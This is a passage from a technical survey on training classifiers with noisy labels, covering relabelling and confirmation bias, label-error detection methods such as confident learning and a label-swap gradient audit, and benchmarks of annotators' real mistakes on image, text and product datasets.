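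They argue that a wrong label can still be useful. For example, the review "The movie was by no means great" might be mislabelled as positive. A model that knows nothing about sentiment can still learn from it that "great" is a positive word, but the example becomes harmful once the model has begun to learn about negation. However, the comparison batch also contains wrong labels, so if many errors share a pattern, the average weight change will partly favour them.

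### Confirmation bias

A network that relabels examples from its own predictions can repeat its own errors and become more confident in them, which researchers call confirmation bias. Suppose a network gives a photo of a dog a 60% probability of being a cat and 40% of being a dog. Sharpening these probabilities by squaring and rescaling them produces a training target of 69% cat. If the network fits each target exactly, the next two targets are 84% and 96% cat, without any new information about the photo. The network's loss on the cat label is then small, so a check based on loss will not catch the mistake.

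Early-learning regularisation has the same weakness. If the running average assigns 90% probability to a wrong class, the extra term cancels most of the gradient from a correct label. This is most likely for hard examples, which the network tends to misclassify early in training.

Relabelling can help despite confirmation bias, because similar photos with correct labels can correct a network's wrong guess. Albert, Arazo and colleagues tested relabelling on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise in *Is your noise correction noisy?*. Accuracy was 66.3% without correction and 74.5% when the network replaced every label it flagged with a guess. Giving less weight to doubtful guesses raised it only to 75.6%. When they also trained the network to give photos of the same class similar features, the same weighting produced a slightly larger gain, from 76.2% to 77.4%.

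Albert and colleagues' filter averages the network's predictions for two altered copies of a photo, sharpens the average into a guessed label, and measures how badly the prediction for the original photo fits that guess. Guesses that fit badly get little weight. The filter can't catch an error the network makes on all three versions, and Albert and colleagues found that wrong guesses became harder to detect as training went on.

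### Checking the guess as well as the label

DivideMix uses one number, w, to weight both the given label and the network's prediction. If w is 0.6, the label gets a weight of 0.6 and the prediction gets 0.4. If w is below 0.5, the prediction replaces the label, however unreliable that prediction is. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, argue that this can replace one error with another. They found that among the CIFAR-100N photos whose human-given labels appeared most trustworthy, the network's prediction matched the given label 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7% of the time.

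They also examined how label noise affects features at different depths of a network. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, 29.0% of mislabelled photos lay closer to the centre of their wrong class than to that of their true class in the first group of layers, compared with 99.7% in the last group. The network's guesses come from the last layers, so they are based on the features that the noise has distorted most.

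The TRACE method scores the given label and the network's guess separately. The label's score, s, combines its loss, the agreement between two networks, and how stable the photo's similarities to other photos are from early to late layers. The guess's score, g, depends on the network's confidence in it. The label gets a weight of s and the guess a weight of (1 − s) × g, so the network learns little from the photo if both scores are low. For example, if s is 0.2 and g is 0.3, the weights are 0.2 and 0.24, and the photo counts for less than half as much as a fully trusted one.

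TRACE needs no clean labels and can be added to existing methods. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, and its last column gives the average gain over ten settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. RoLR and ANNE are newer methods that also combine selection and relabelling.

| Base method | 80% symmetric, alone | With TRACE | 40% to one other class, alone | With TRACE | Average gain, ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
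| DivideMix | 59.6% | 61.0% | 52.3% | 53.8% | 0.82 points |
| RoLR | 66.2% | 68.0% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 1.16 points |
| ANNE | 73.0% | 74.2% | 66.4% | 67.2% | 0.70 points |

The gains are consistent but small, and the choice of base method matters much more. One reason the gains are small may be that the score for the guess is still the network's own confidence. Among the apparently trustworthy photos from CIFAR-100N, 19.2% had guesses that were both confident and wrong, which a confidence score will not filter out.

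Sun and colleagues' 2026 method accepts a label as clean if the network's prediction matches it closely or if the labels of the nearest neighbours pass the same test. Each class has its own threshold, which adjusts during training, so the user doesn't have to set a drop rate. If the network's predictions for two altered copies of a photo are very different, the method treats the photo as belonging to none of the known classes. No relabelling can be correct for such photos, so the network learns only which classes they do not belong to.

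### Using a small clean set

A more direct remedy for confirmation bias is to check the network against labels that it did not produce. In meta-learning with noisy labels, a small set of trusted examples determines how the network uses the large noisy set. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed a version in which each noisy example has a weight between 0 and 1. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let g be the gradient of the loss on the clean set. After each step, the weight changes in proportion to

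gᵢ · g.

If this product is positive, training on the example also lowers the loss on the clean set, so the method raises the example's weight. It lowers the weight if the product is negative.

They proved that training has three phases when the network is very wide, the learning rate is small, there are two classes, and examples affect the network in similar ways if they share a class and in opposite ways if they don't. In the first phase, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of wrongly labelled ones fall to 0. In the second, the weights stay there while the network learns the clean set. In the third, the network fits the clean set almost perfectly and g is close to zero, so small approximation errors can move the weights and wrong labels may start to count again. In an experiment with two MNIST classes, the weights of wrong labels drifted only slightly above zero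 in this phase. The result suggests that a clean set stops being useful for filtering once the network has learned it, so it may be better to freeze the example weights before then.

The clean set can also train a second network to correct labels. This network receives a photo's features and given label and outputs a soft label for the main network to learn from. The main network's loss on the clean set then shows whether the corrections helped. This is slow to compute because it requires tracing how each correction changes the main network's training. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) tested a faster approximation on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. The loss on the clean set fell as intended, but test accuracy dropped well below that of the slower method. The main network had overfitted the clean set, and the correcting network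 no longer received a direct signal from the clean set. The final method partly addresses this by mixing both networks' predictions when computing the loss on the clean set.

If enough clean data are available, it may be simpler to train on them last. Ding and colleagues tested this on Clothing1M, a million photos from shopping websites with about 39% of the labels wrong. Their method of dropping suspect labels scored 77.3%, compared with 69.8% for a loss correction. After further training on 50,000 photos with clean labels, both networks scored 80.4%, so dropping labels no longer gave an advantage. Training on the clean photos alone gave about 75%.

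## Experiments on detecting wrong labels before retraining

Co-teaching and DivideMix identify suspect labels while the network trains. Another approach is to train a first model only to find suspect labels, remove or correct them, and then train a new model from scratch. This takes longer, but people can check the suspect labels, and any kind of model can be trained on the cleaned data.

### Confident learning

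The basic filter flags every label that differs from the model's prediction. If the model is more confident about some classes than others, it will flag too many labels in the classes it tends to underrate. Confident learning, a widely used method, corrects for this by giving each class its own threshold. Pickler and colleagues set out the steps:

1. Collect out-of-sample probabilities for every example, usually by splitting the data into parts.
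2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives that class over all the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Find each example's likely label, which is the class whose probability exceeds its threshold. If several do, take the most probable. If none does, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples by given label and likely label. Scale up each row of this table to make up for the examples left out.
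5. The entries where the two labels differ estimate how many labels are wrong. Prune that many examples.

Here are ten photos, five labelled "cat" and five "dog":

| Photo | Given label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 98% | 2% | cat |
| B | cat | 96% | 4% | cat |
| C | cat | 94% | 6% | cat |
| D | cat | 92% | 8% | cat |
| E | cat | 40% | 60% | dog |
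| F | dog | 20% | 80% | dog |
| G | dog | 30% | 70% | dog |
| H | dog | 40% | 60% | dog |
| I | dog | 55% | 45% | none |
| J | dog | 95% | 5% | cat |

The threshold for cats is the average of 98%, 96%, 94%, 92% and 40%, which is 84%. The threshold for dogs is only 52%. The basic filter would flag photo I, because the model gives it a 55% probability of being a cat. But this model usually gives cats much higher probabilities, so 55% is weak evidence, and confident learning leaves the photo out of the count.

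| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog | Left out | Likely cat, scaled | Likely dog, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

The estimated number of wrong labels is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, or 22.5% of the ten photos. For each given label, one pruning rule removes the examples with the lowest probability for that label, here E and J. With 1,000 photos like each of the ten, the rule would remove 1,250 "dog" photos, including all those like J and a quarter of those like I. For each pair of given and likely labels, another rule removes the examples with the largest gap between the two probabilities.

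The thresholds come from the noisy labels, so they can be no more reliable than those labels. Pickler and colleagues found that most detection methods did no better than guessing on one Clothing1M class, which has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones.

### Scores from training history and from neighbours

A network's predictions early in training can reveal a wrong label that it later memorises. The area under the margin uses the whole history. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, define it as the average, over checkpoints saved during training, of

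(probability of the given label) − (highest probability of any other class).

Suppose a photo of a cat is labelled "dog", and its margins at five checkpoints are −0.7, −0.6, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. By the last checkpoint the network has memorised the label, so the margin looks like that of a correctly labelled photo. But the average margin is −0.04, far below the average for an easy photo with a correct label, whose margin is high almost from the start.

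TracIn also uses saved checkpoints, but it adds up each example's self-influence across them. Self-influence estimates how much one training step on an example would lower the loss on that example. For a small step, it is proportional to the squared length of the example's gradient. The network has to change a lot to memorise a wrong label, so mislabelled examples have high totals.

Other scores compare an example's features with those of other examples. In *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure the share of an example's nearest neighbours that have a different label. The number of neighbours is the square root of the number of examples with the same label, so they use about 71 neighbours for an example in a class with 5,000 labels. They combine this share with the distance to the nearest cluster centre and, in one version,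 with a measure of prediction error during training. They then fit two bell-shaped clusters to these values and remove the examples in the noisier one, so they don't need to set a threshold or know the noise rate. On a 100-class part of ImageNet with 40% symmetric noise, this caught at least 98% of the wrong labels, but they tested only symmetric noise, which is the easiest kind to detect.

In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) take two classes of medical images and fit a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class. They flag a label if the image's features are much more likely under the other class's distribution. They developed this method because they found that confident learning achieved its high precision by missing many wrong labels. In one example, the network made 33.8% fewer errors on test images after they corrected the flagged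 labels and trained it further.

### A benchmark of detection methods

Pickler and colleagues compared these kinds of score in 17 settings. Six used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with planted errors, four used images with real errors (two versions of CIFAR-10N, Clothing1M and Food-101N), and seven used tabular data such as heart measurements and credit card transactions. Each method flagged as many labels as were actually wrong. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels each method missed. In the second and third columns, all mislabeled examples of a class have the label of one other class.

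| Score | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 20% to one class | CIFAR-100, 20% to one class | CIFAR-10N, noisiest labels | Clothing1M | Food-101N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the last pass | 9.0% | 13.3% | 49.3% | 15.8% | 32.3% | 43.8% |
| Loss, averaged over passes | 7.5% | 15.6% | 47.1% | 17.2% | 32.1% | 36.2% |
| Area under the margin | 7.1% | 8.3% | 22.2% | 13.1% | 29.1% | 37.7% |
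| Margin of averaged probabilities | 7.2% | 6.1% | 17.7% | 12.6% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| Confident learning, pruned by class | 9.3% | 33.1% | 63.1% | 16.5% | 38.4% | 44.7% |

The score in the fourth row averages the network's probabilities over all passes and then computes the margin between the given label and the most probable other label. Pickler and colleagues introduced this combination and recommend it as the default. Counting how often the prediction differed from the label during training was slightly better on CIFAR-10 when errors went to one class, though, and averaged probabilities without the margin did best on Food-101N. A more complex method based on clustering did best on several of the tabular datasets but badly on many of the image datasets.

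The choice of score made little difference with symmetric noise, but it made a large difference when mislabeled examples of a class were all given the same wrong label. This is because the loss depends only on the probability of the given label, while the margin also depends on the most likely other class. Suppose a network gives one photo's label 40% and another class 55%, and gives a second photo's label 40% while spreading the rest thinly over many classes. Both photos have a loss of 0.92, but the first has a lower margin. Human errors also tend to confuse particular pairs of classes, which may be why margins did well on CIFAR-10N and Clothing1M.

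Confident learning sets its own number of labels to flag, so fixing that number could put it at a disadvantage. Pickler and colleagues therefore also compared methods using the number set by confident learning. On CIFAR-10 with errors to one class, confident learning missed 13.6% of the wrong labels and the margin of averaged probabilities missed 1.5%. On Food-101N, they missed 33.6% and 23.9%, respectively.

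Out-of-sample predictions, the standard remedy for memorisation, often made detection worse. On CIFAR-10 with errors to one class, they raised the share of wrong labels missed by the margin after the last pass from 11.7% to 29.1%. Pickler and colleagues suggest that the models making these predictions were weaker because they had less training data, and that probabilities from different models may not be comparable. They also stopped training when accuracy on noisy validation data peaked, so most of their networks had memorised few wrong labels. On a table of human activity data where the network had memorised many, out-of-sample predictions reduced the share missed from 31.8% to 25.7%, but averaging the margin over the passes of a single network reduced it to 7.7%.

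### Calibration and rare classes

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, of the messages it gives a 30% probability of being spam, 30% are spam. Models trained on unbalanced data often give rare classes too little probability, which causes a detector to flag correct labels for those classes as wrong.

Chibane and colleagues give an example in which simple keyword rules labelled text messages, about 90% of them legitimate. The five most suspicious labels by area under the margin were all "spam", and three of them were correct. After calibration, the top five included two spam messages that the rules had labelled legitimate.

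Calibrating a model means comparing its probabilities with the labels of held-out examples and learning a correction. If messages given a 30% probability of being spam are spam 60% of the time, the correction raises 30% to 60%. Chibane and colleagues tested calibration on 19 text and tabular datasets labeled by rules such as "a review containing 'pleasant' is positive". They scored the labels with four detectors, including confident learning and the area under the margin, then removed the most suspicious labels and trained a linear classifier on the rest. Without calibration, the detectors removed a disproportionate share of the rare classes. Calibration corrected this and significantly lowered the classifier's test loss for all four detectors.

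Calibration began to help with a few dozen correctly labelled examples, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. When the calibration labels contained the same kinds of error as the training labels, calibration worsened the results about as often as it improved them. Chibane and colleagues also used clean labels to decide how much data to remove, so their results show what a detector can do with a small trusted set.

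### Finding wrong labels after the network has memorised them

Sometimes only a finished model and its training data are available, without checkpoints or clean labels. Li and colleagues studied this case by training pretrained image networks for forty passes over the data, long enough to memorise nearly all the wrong labels. The table shows the share of labels that different methods flagged for one of these networks. For comparison, 39.4% of the labels checked in CIFAR-10N and 41.3% of those checked in CIFAR-100N were wrong.

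| Method | CIFAR-10N, 2 passes | CIFAR-10N, 40 passes | CIFAR-100N, 2 passes | CIFAR-100N, 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction differs from label | 39.5% | 0.6% | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Most of the ten nearest neighbours have another label | 45.0% | 9.0% | 50.8% | 4.0% |
| Label-swap audit | 38.8% | 28.9% | 40.3% | 19.2% |

The disagreements almost vanish once the network has memorised its labels. Neighbours also lose most of their usefulness, because memorising a wrong label moves the photo's features towards the wrong class. Neighbours can be misleading early in training too. With 60% symmetric noise, most of a photo's neighbours have wrong labels, so by chance they outvote a correct label about 63% of the time. The neighbour vote flagged 84.9% of labels in that setting, although only 58.4% were wrong.

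The label-swap audit, which Li and colleagues introduced, uses gradients. Let p be the probability that the network gives to an example's label. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is

−(1 − p) × (gradient of the label's score − gradient of the other class's score),

where the scores are the numbers that the network converts into probabilities. If p is 10%, the factor 1 − p is 0.9. Once the network has memorised the label and p is 99.9%, the factor is 0.001, so the gradient becomes tiny, as it is for a correct label. This is why the loss and the length of the gradient stop revealing the error. But the factor shrinks every part of the gradient equally. If we divide the gradient by its total size, the factor cancels, leaving the pattern of which weights the example would change most. With more classes, a weighted average of their scores replaces the other class's score, and the factor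 still cancels.

This pattern depends on both the photo and its label. The gradient for a layer's weights is a product of the layer's input, which reflects what the photo shows, and an error signal, which depends on the label. A photo of a cat labelled "dog" combines a cat's input with a dog's error signal, so its pattern resembles neither class. Changing the label to "cat" makes both parts match. The audit tests for this:

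1. For each example, compute the gradient of certain weights in the network's last four blocks. Take absolute values and divide by their sum.
2. Average these patterns over all the examples with each given label.
3. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's pattern.
4. Recompute the pattern as if the example had that class's label. Flag the example if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted the old one.

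The fit is the similarity to the class's average minus the highest similarity to any other class's average. The test needs no threshold.

The algebra shows that the pattern does not shrink, but memorisation can still distort it. An audit that used only the network's final layer worked well after two passes and poorly after forty. The four blocks retained the information, which is consistent with Fan and Li's finding that label noise distorts the last layers most. Li and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. Normalisation was also essential. On CIFAR-10N after forty passes, the audit scored 0.965 with normalisation and 0.784 without it, while ranking labels by their loss scored 0.757.

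Across 22 noisy image settings, the audit averaged 0.949 and beat every other score that used only the finished network. TracIn, which requires checkpoints, averaged 0.935. But anyone who can train the network again for two passes may not need the audit, because the ordinary loss after two passes scored 0.980 on CIFAR-10N, higher than the audit of the finished network.

Li and colleagues also compared the audit with confident learning in the 11 settings that used one of the networks:

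| | Confident learning | Label-swap audit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work for a CIFAR dataset | Four more training runs, 23 minutes | 14 seconds for 5,000 images |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| Precision | 85% | 94% |
| Labels flagged, relative to the true number of wrong ones | 93% | 74% |
| Labels flagged in clean CIFAR-100 | 4.6% | 1.0% |

The difference in AUC was not statistically significant. Confident learning finds more of the wrong labels than the audit but also flags more correct ones. On CIFAR-100N, it caught about 70% of the errors with 84% precision, while the audit caught 45% with 96% precision.

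The audit did much better than confident learning when all the mislabeled examples from a class were given the label of one related class. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise of this kind, the audit had an AUC of 0.935 and a precision of 95%, compared with 0.691 and 56% for confident learning. The models that confident learning trained on the rest of the data had probably learned these regular errors, so their predictions often repeated them.

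### Removing the flags and training again

Li and colleagues then removed the examples the audit had flagged and retrained with the same settings. Accuracy rose in all 22 cases with noisy labels, by 11.5 points on average and up to 47. Removing the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction, so the gain depended on which examples they removed. With clean labels, the audit flagged at most 1.2% of the training set, and removing those examples changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

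The table shows test accuracy for one of the networks, including two other ways of choosing which examples to remove.

| Training labels | Nothing removed | Audit's flags | Random examples | Highest loss | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | 94.6% | 96.3% | 94.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | 72.1% | 89.1% | 73.0% | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong | 68.9% | 75.7% | 68.9% | 73.0% | 78.9% |
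| Food-101N, 18% wrong | 80.3% | 82.2% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 48.1% | 94.7% | 49.9% | 75.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | 54.1% | 86.9% | 54.8% | 79.8% | 83.2% |

Over the 11 settings with this network, the audit and confident learning were almost equal on average, at 90.2% and 90.3%. Confident learning was at least slightly ahead on all six sets of human or web labels, and the audit was ahead in four of the five symmetric settings. On CIFAR-100N, confident learning removed a third of the data, including many correct labels, and still gave a better network than the audit, which removed a fifth. Catching more errors outweighed the loss of some good examples there, as it did with Brodley and Friedl's majority filter.

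Li and colleagues deliberately trained the original networks well past the point where test accuracy peaked, so these gains do not show how much the audit would help someone who already stops training at that point. Other studies of removal have not always found a gain.

### Text, related classes and disputed images

The audit was much weaker on text. Li and colleagues trained three language models to classify news articles, where 37.8% of the human labels were wrong, and two of them on three other tasks with 40% symmetric noise. The audit's average AUC was 0.723, better than the 0.53 to 0.58 of the other scores that used only the finished model, but below TracIn's 0.760. Once the models had memorised the errors, the audit usually flagged between 1% and 12% of the labels, although nearly 40% were wrong. With the RoBERTa model, it caught only about 2% of the wrong labels on the news articles.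 If the audit flags few labels in a finished text model, that is therefore not evidence that the labels are clean.

On images, too, the audit mostly missed errors that are easy to make. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into broader categories, such as trees, and 35% of the human errors in CIFAR-100N confuse two classes in the same category. The audit caught 28% of these errors and 54% of the rest. Removing the caught errors would therefore lower the noise rate but leave errors that follow more of a pattern, with confusions within a category rising from 35% to about 46% of the errors.

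To study disputed photos, Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 annotators' answers for each of 10,000 photos. They trained on one randomly chosen answer per photo, and 5.1% of these answers were wrong. Disputed photos, where fewer than 90% of the annotators had chosen the true class, accounted for 62% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. For one network, the audit caught between 11% and 18% of the wrong answers on disputed photos and 39% on the others.

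This low recall is not necessarily a fault. Some of these photos are probably ambiguous, and a detector would lose recall by keeping a legitimate minority answer. The test cannot distinguish such answers from labeling mistakes.

### Labels taken as true

Most of these experiments treat a dataset's original labels as correct, although some are wrong. Suppose researchers plant errors in 5% of a dataset in which another 5% of the labels were already wrong. A perfect detector would flag both groups, but only the planted errors would count as correct flags, so its measured precision would be about 50%. Guo's results suggest that more than 5% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong.

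Measured recall can be too high if a detector catches most of the planted errors but few of the original ones, because the test doesn't count the original errors that the detector missed. People can check the flagged labels to find which supposed false alarms are real errors, but this doesn't reveal errors the detector failed to flag.

Retraining avoids some of these problems because it measures accuracy instead of counting flags. But the test images need labels too. If those labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, a network that has learned the mistakes will score higher than one that has not. Removing the mistakes from the training data could then lower the score even if it improves the network.

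## Tests on mistakes that annotators really made

To test a method on annotators' real mistakes, researchers need, for each example, both an ordinary annotator's label and one they trust enough to treat as correct. Few datasets have both, so most of the evidence comes from a handful of benchmarks.

### How the benchmarks are built

One way is to take a dataset with trusted labels and pay other people to label it again. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, did this with the 50,000 training photos of CIFAR-10. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, earned three cents for every ten photos. Three workers labelled each photo, and the original labels served as the truth. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several versions:

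| Version | Label used | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single worker | The first, second or third answer | 17–18% |
| Majority | The most common answer, or a random one if all three differ | 9% |
| Worst | A wrong answer, if any worker gave one | 40% |

Hiring careless workers would not produce the 40% version, because building it requires knowing the true labels. The three workers all gave the same label to 60.3% of the photos, and that label was correct for 59.8% of all photos, so they agreed on a wrong label for only about 0.5%.

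Each photo in CIFAR-100N has a label from one worker, who chose one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it. The workers got the class wrong for 40.2% of photos and the group wrong for 25.6%.

People have checked only a subset of the labels on the web photos in Clothing1M and Food-101N, so the noise rates of about 38% and 20% are estimates. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) introduced a benchmark that lets researchers set the rate of web errors, from 0% to 80%, by mixing wrongly labelled web images into two existing image datasets. Wei, Zhu and colleagues object that this kind of intervention may disturb the natural pattern of errors.

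In *NoisyAG-News* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), 60 people labeled 50,000 news articles as world, sports, business, or science and technology. Each article got three labels, and 21% to 23% of the labels were wrong. Majority voting lowered the noise rate only to about 20%, whereas it halved the rate in CIFAR-10N. All three annotators were wrong on about 10% of the articles, compared with the 1% or so expected if their errors were independent. The mistakes are therefore concentrated on particular articles, and collecting more labels from similar annotators would not remove them.

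*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of products from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. It includes 74,094 products that sellers had listed in the wrong category, which were found when customers complained or Allegro's experts tidied the listings. The other 428,216 are popular products whose categories the experts monitor. The dataset has 5,692 categories, and 15% of its labels are wrong.

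### Natural and injected errors at the same rate

Annotators tend to confuse similar classes. In CIFAR-10N, workers confused trucks and cars far more often than other pairs. In CIFAR-100N, the most common label for photos of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong, so an ordinary model would learn the wrong answer for those classes even with unlimited data. Many categories in AlleNoise have the same problem. Sellers often list safety shoes as ankle boots or derby shoes, and all-season tyres as summer tyres.

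Annotators' mistakes depend on the particular example as well as its class. To isolate the effect of the example, researchers inject errors that confuse each pair of classes as often as the annotators did, but choose the affected examples at random. The table compares the test accuracy of ordinary training on the annotators' errors and on the injected ones. For AlleNoise, the injected errors instead swap the categories that a classifier most often confuses. The model for NoisyAG-News is BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text.

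| Dataset | Noise rate | Clean labels | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority | 9% | 92.9% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, first worker | 17% | 92.9% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40% | 92.9% | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 76.7% | 56.7% | 55.5% |
| NoisyAG-News | 20% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| NoisyAG-News | 38% | 93.4% | 87.9% | 77.4% |
| AlleNoise | 15% | 74.9% | 70.8% | 63.7% |

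With 20% noise on the news articles, injected errors lowered BERT's accuracy by 1 point, while human errors lowered it by 7.6. On CIFAR-100N, however, the two kinds of error did almost equal damage, perhaps because the class confusions alone were already so harmful. Natural errors can even do less harm than random ones, as Iscen and colleagues found when they tested image-search errors with ordinary training.

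### Errors that a model learns as a rule

Wei, Zhu and colleagues checked whether the errors depend on the photo. They divided the photos of each true class into five groups with similar features and counted the wrong labels in each group. The mix of labels differed clearly between groups of the same class, but was nearly the same across groups when the errors were injected. Networks also became confident in wrong predictions more readily when they trained on the human labels than when they trained on labels with injected errors.

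Huang and colleagues tracked the order in which a model learned the news labels. With injected errors, it first predicted the true topic for most of the mislabelled articles and fitted their wrong labels later, as in the experiments on early learning. With human errors, it matched many of the wrong labels from the start, and its accuracy in predicting the true topics of the mislabelled articles began low and fell further. Stopping training early is much less useful with human errors, because the model has no early phase in which its predictions differ from most of the wrong labels.

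The model also repeated the annotators' mistakes on articles outside its training data. When annotators had mislabelled one of these articles, the model predicted their label more often than the true one. It can't have memorised labels it wasn't trained on, so it must have learned the annotators' habits from other articles.

Rączkowska and colleagues measured the same effect on held-out products that sellers had put in the wrong category. By the end of training, models predicted the seller's wrong category up to 70% of the time. The figure was close to zero for symmetric noise and 2% to 8% for the most realistic injected errors. A filter that flags labels that differ from out-of-sample predictions could therefore miss up to 70% of these mistakes.

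Natural errors are also harder to find with scores based on training history. In the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, the margin of averaged probabilities missed 23% of the wrong labels in the majority version of CIFAR-10N, compared with 13% in the worst version and 7% under 20% symmetric noise. Part of this difference arises because precision and recall tend to fall when wrong labels are rare. Majority voting also removes slips that only one worker made, so a larger share of the remaining errors are ones that several people found plausible.

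### Large gains on images, small ones on text

The image results of Wei, Zhu and colleagues do not fit the reasonable expectation that methods developed on injected errors help less with human errors.

| Method | Clean CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10N, majority | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 92.9% | 87.8% | 77.7% | 55.5% |
| Co-teaching+ | 92.4% | 90.6% | 83.3% | 57.9% |
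| Early-learning regularisation, full version | 95.4% | 94.8% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| DivideMix | 95.4% | 95.0% | 92.6% | 71.1% |

On the worst labels, DivideMix gained 15 points over plain training. With injected errors that had the same class confusions, it gained only 6, because plain training did much better there. Some of its advantage is unrelated to label noise, since it also beat plain training by 2.5 points when every label was clean. Still, these results are the best evidence for these methods, because they show that the methods work on real mistakes in labeling small photos.

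The gains disappeared on product titles. The second column below shows accuracy when 15% of the labels in each category are switched to one other category. Self-paced learning also drops examples with a high loss.

| Method | Injected errors | Sellers' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 73.2% | 63.7% |
| Co-teaching | 72.0% | 63.3% |
| Co-teaching+ | 69.8% | 61.1% |
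| Self-paced learning | 68.3% | 59.1% |

None of the nine methods that Rączkowska and colleagues tested improved on plain training by more than 0.02 points. The three that significantly lowered accuracy all filter examples. They repeated fewer of the sellers' mistakes but misclassified more of the correctly labelled products. Rączkowska and colleagues suspect that the filters discarded information about small categories that the rest of the data could not replace. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photos in every class, so a filter can discard many correctly labelled photos there and still leave enough for training.

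Results on the news articles were similar. In this comparison, with human errors in 38% of the labels, BERT scored 77.7% without a special method, 77.1% with co-teaching and 76.6% with label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels. Only a loss correction that used prior information about which classes were confused with each other helped much, raising accuracy to 83.0%. When errors were instead injected artificially at the same confusion rates, co-teaching lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 75.2%.

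### What pretraining changed

An earlier study had reported a 30% improvement from handling label noise in a text classifier without large-scale pretraining. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, tested whether BERT benefits similarly. They injected errors into the labels of news articles and film reviews, and also used short news texts in Hausa and Yorùbá that simple rules had labelled. One rule assigned the topic "Africa" using a list of African countries and capitals. The rules mislabelled 50% of the Hausa texts and 33% of the Yorùbá texts.

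BERT lost only about 10 points on the news articles when 70% of the labels were random errors, which is close to the 75% threshold for four classes. By the squared rule, the 108,000 noisy labels were equivalent to only about 480 clean ones, which suggests that a pretrained model needs few examples for an easy task. On the Hausa texts, errors from the labeling rules lowered BERT's score by up to 35 points.

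The four noise-handling methods added little, even though the researchers gave co-teaching the true noise rate and another method the true confusion rates. The best gain was under 4 points with injected errors and under 1.5 with the rules' errors. This is partly because of the loss, which, when training stopped, separated injected errors from correct labels with an AUC above 0.9 but separated the rules' errors much less well. None of the methods improved the separation. However, the rules' errors came from keyword lists, whose mistakes are more regular than people's.

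Newer language models handled annotators' real errors about as well as BERT did. Huang and colleagues compared BERT with four later models, including RoBERTa and DeBERTa-V3. When errors were injected into 38% of the labels at the annotators' confusion rates, DeBERTa-V3 scored 90.5% and BERT scored 87.9%. With the annotators' own errors, all five models scored between 77.1% and 78.5%. Better pretraining seems to help a model ignore wrong labels that don't fit the text, but not ones that the text makes plausible.

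On images, better pretraining has helped with human errors too, as the earlier results with DINOv2 features show.

### Clean labels for tuning or for training

Many of these methods have settings, such as when to stop training, that researchers often choose by checking accuracy on a validation set with clean labels. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested training the model directly on those clean labels instead. They used eight English text datasets labelled by rules and compared five approaches, including ones that reweight examples, correct labels or train on the model's own predictions. Training on the clean validation set, without the large noisy training set, beat all five in almost every case.

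They then varied the number of clean examples. With fewer than five per class, COSINE, one of the best noise-robust methods, did better using them for validation than a model trained on them directly. On most of the classification tasks, training on the clean examples did better once there were 10 to 20 per class. On a task of finding names in text, it needed 400 clean sentences, only 0.3% of the number of noisy ones.

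Ordinary training on the noisy labels, followed by further training on the clean ones, matched or beat the complicated methods that got the same further training. The noisy data had some value, but with 50 clean examples per class, starting from the noisy labels improved the result by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

The clean examples helped most when about half of their labels agreed with the rules' labels, and accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% agreed. This suggests that one could pay people to label some of the examples a filter flags instead of deleting them, because the correct labels for those examples are more likely to contradict the noisy ones.

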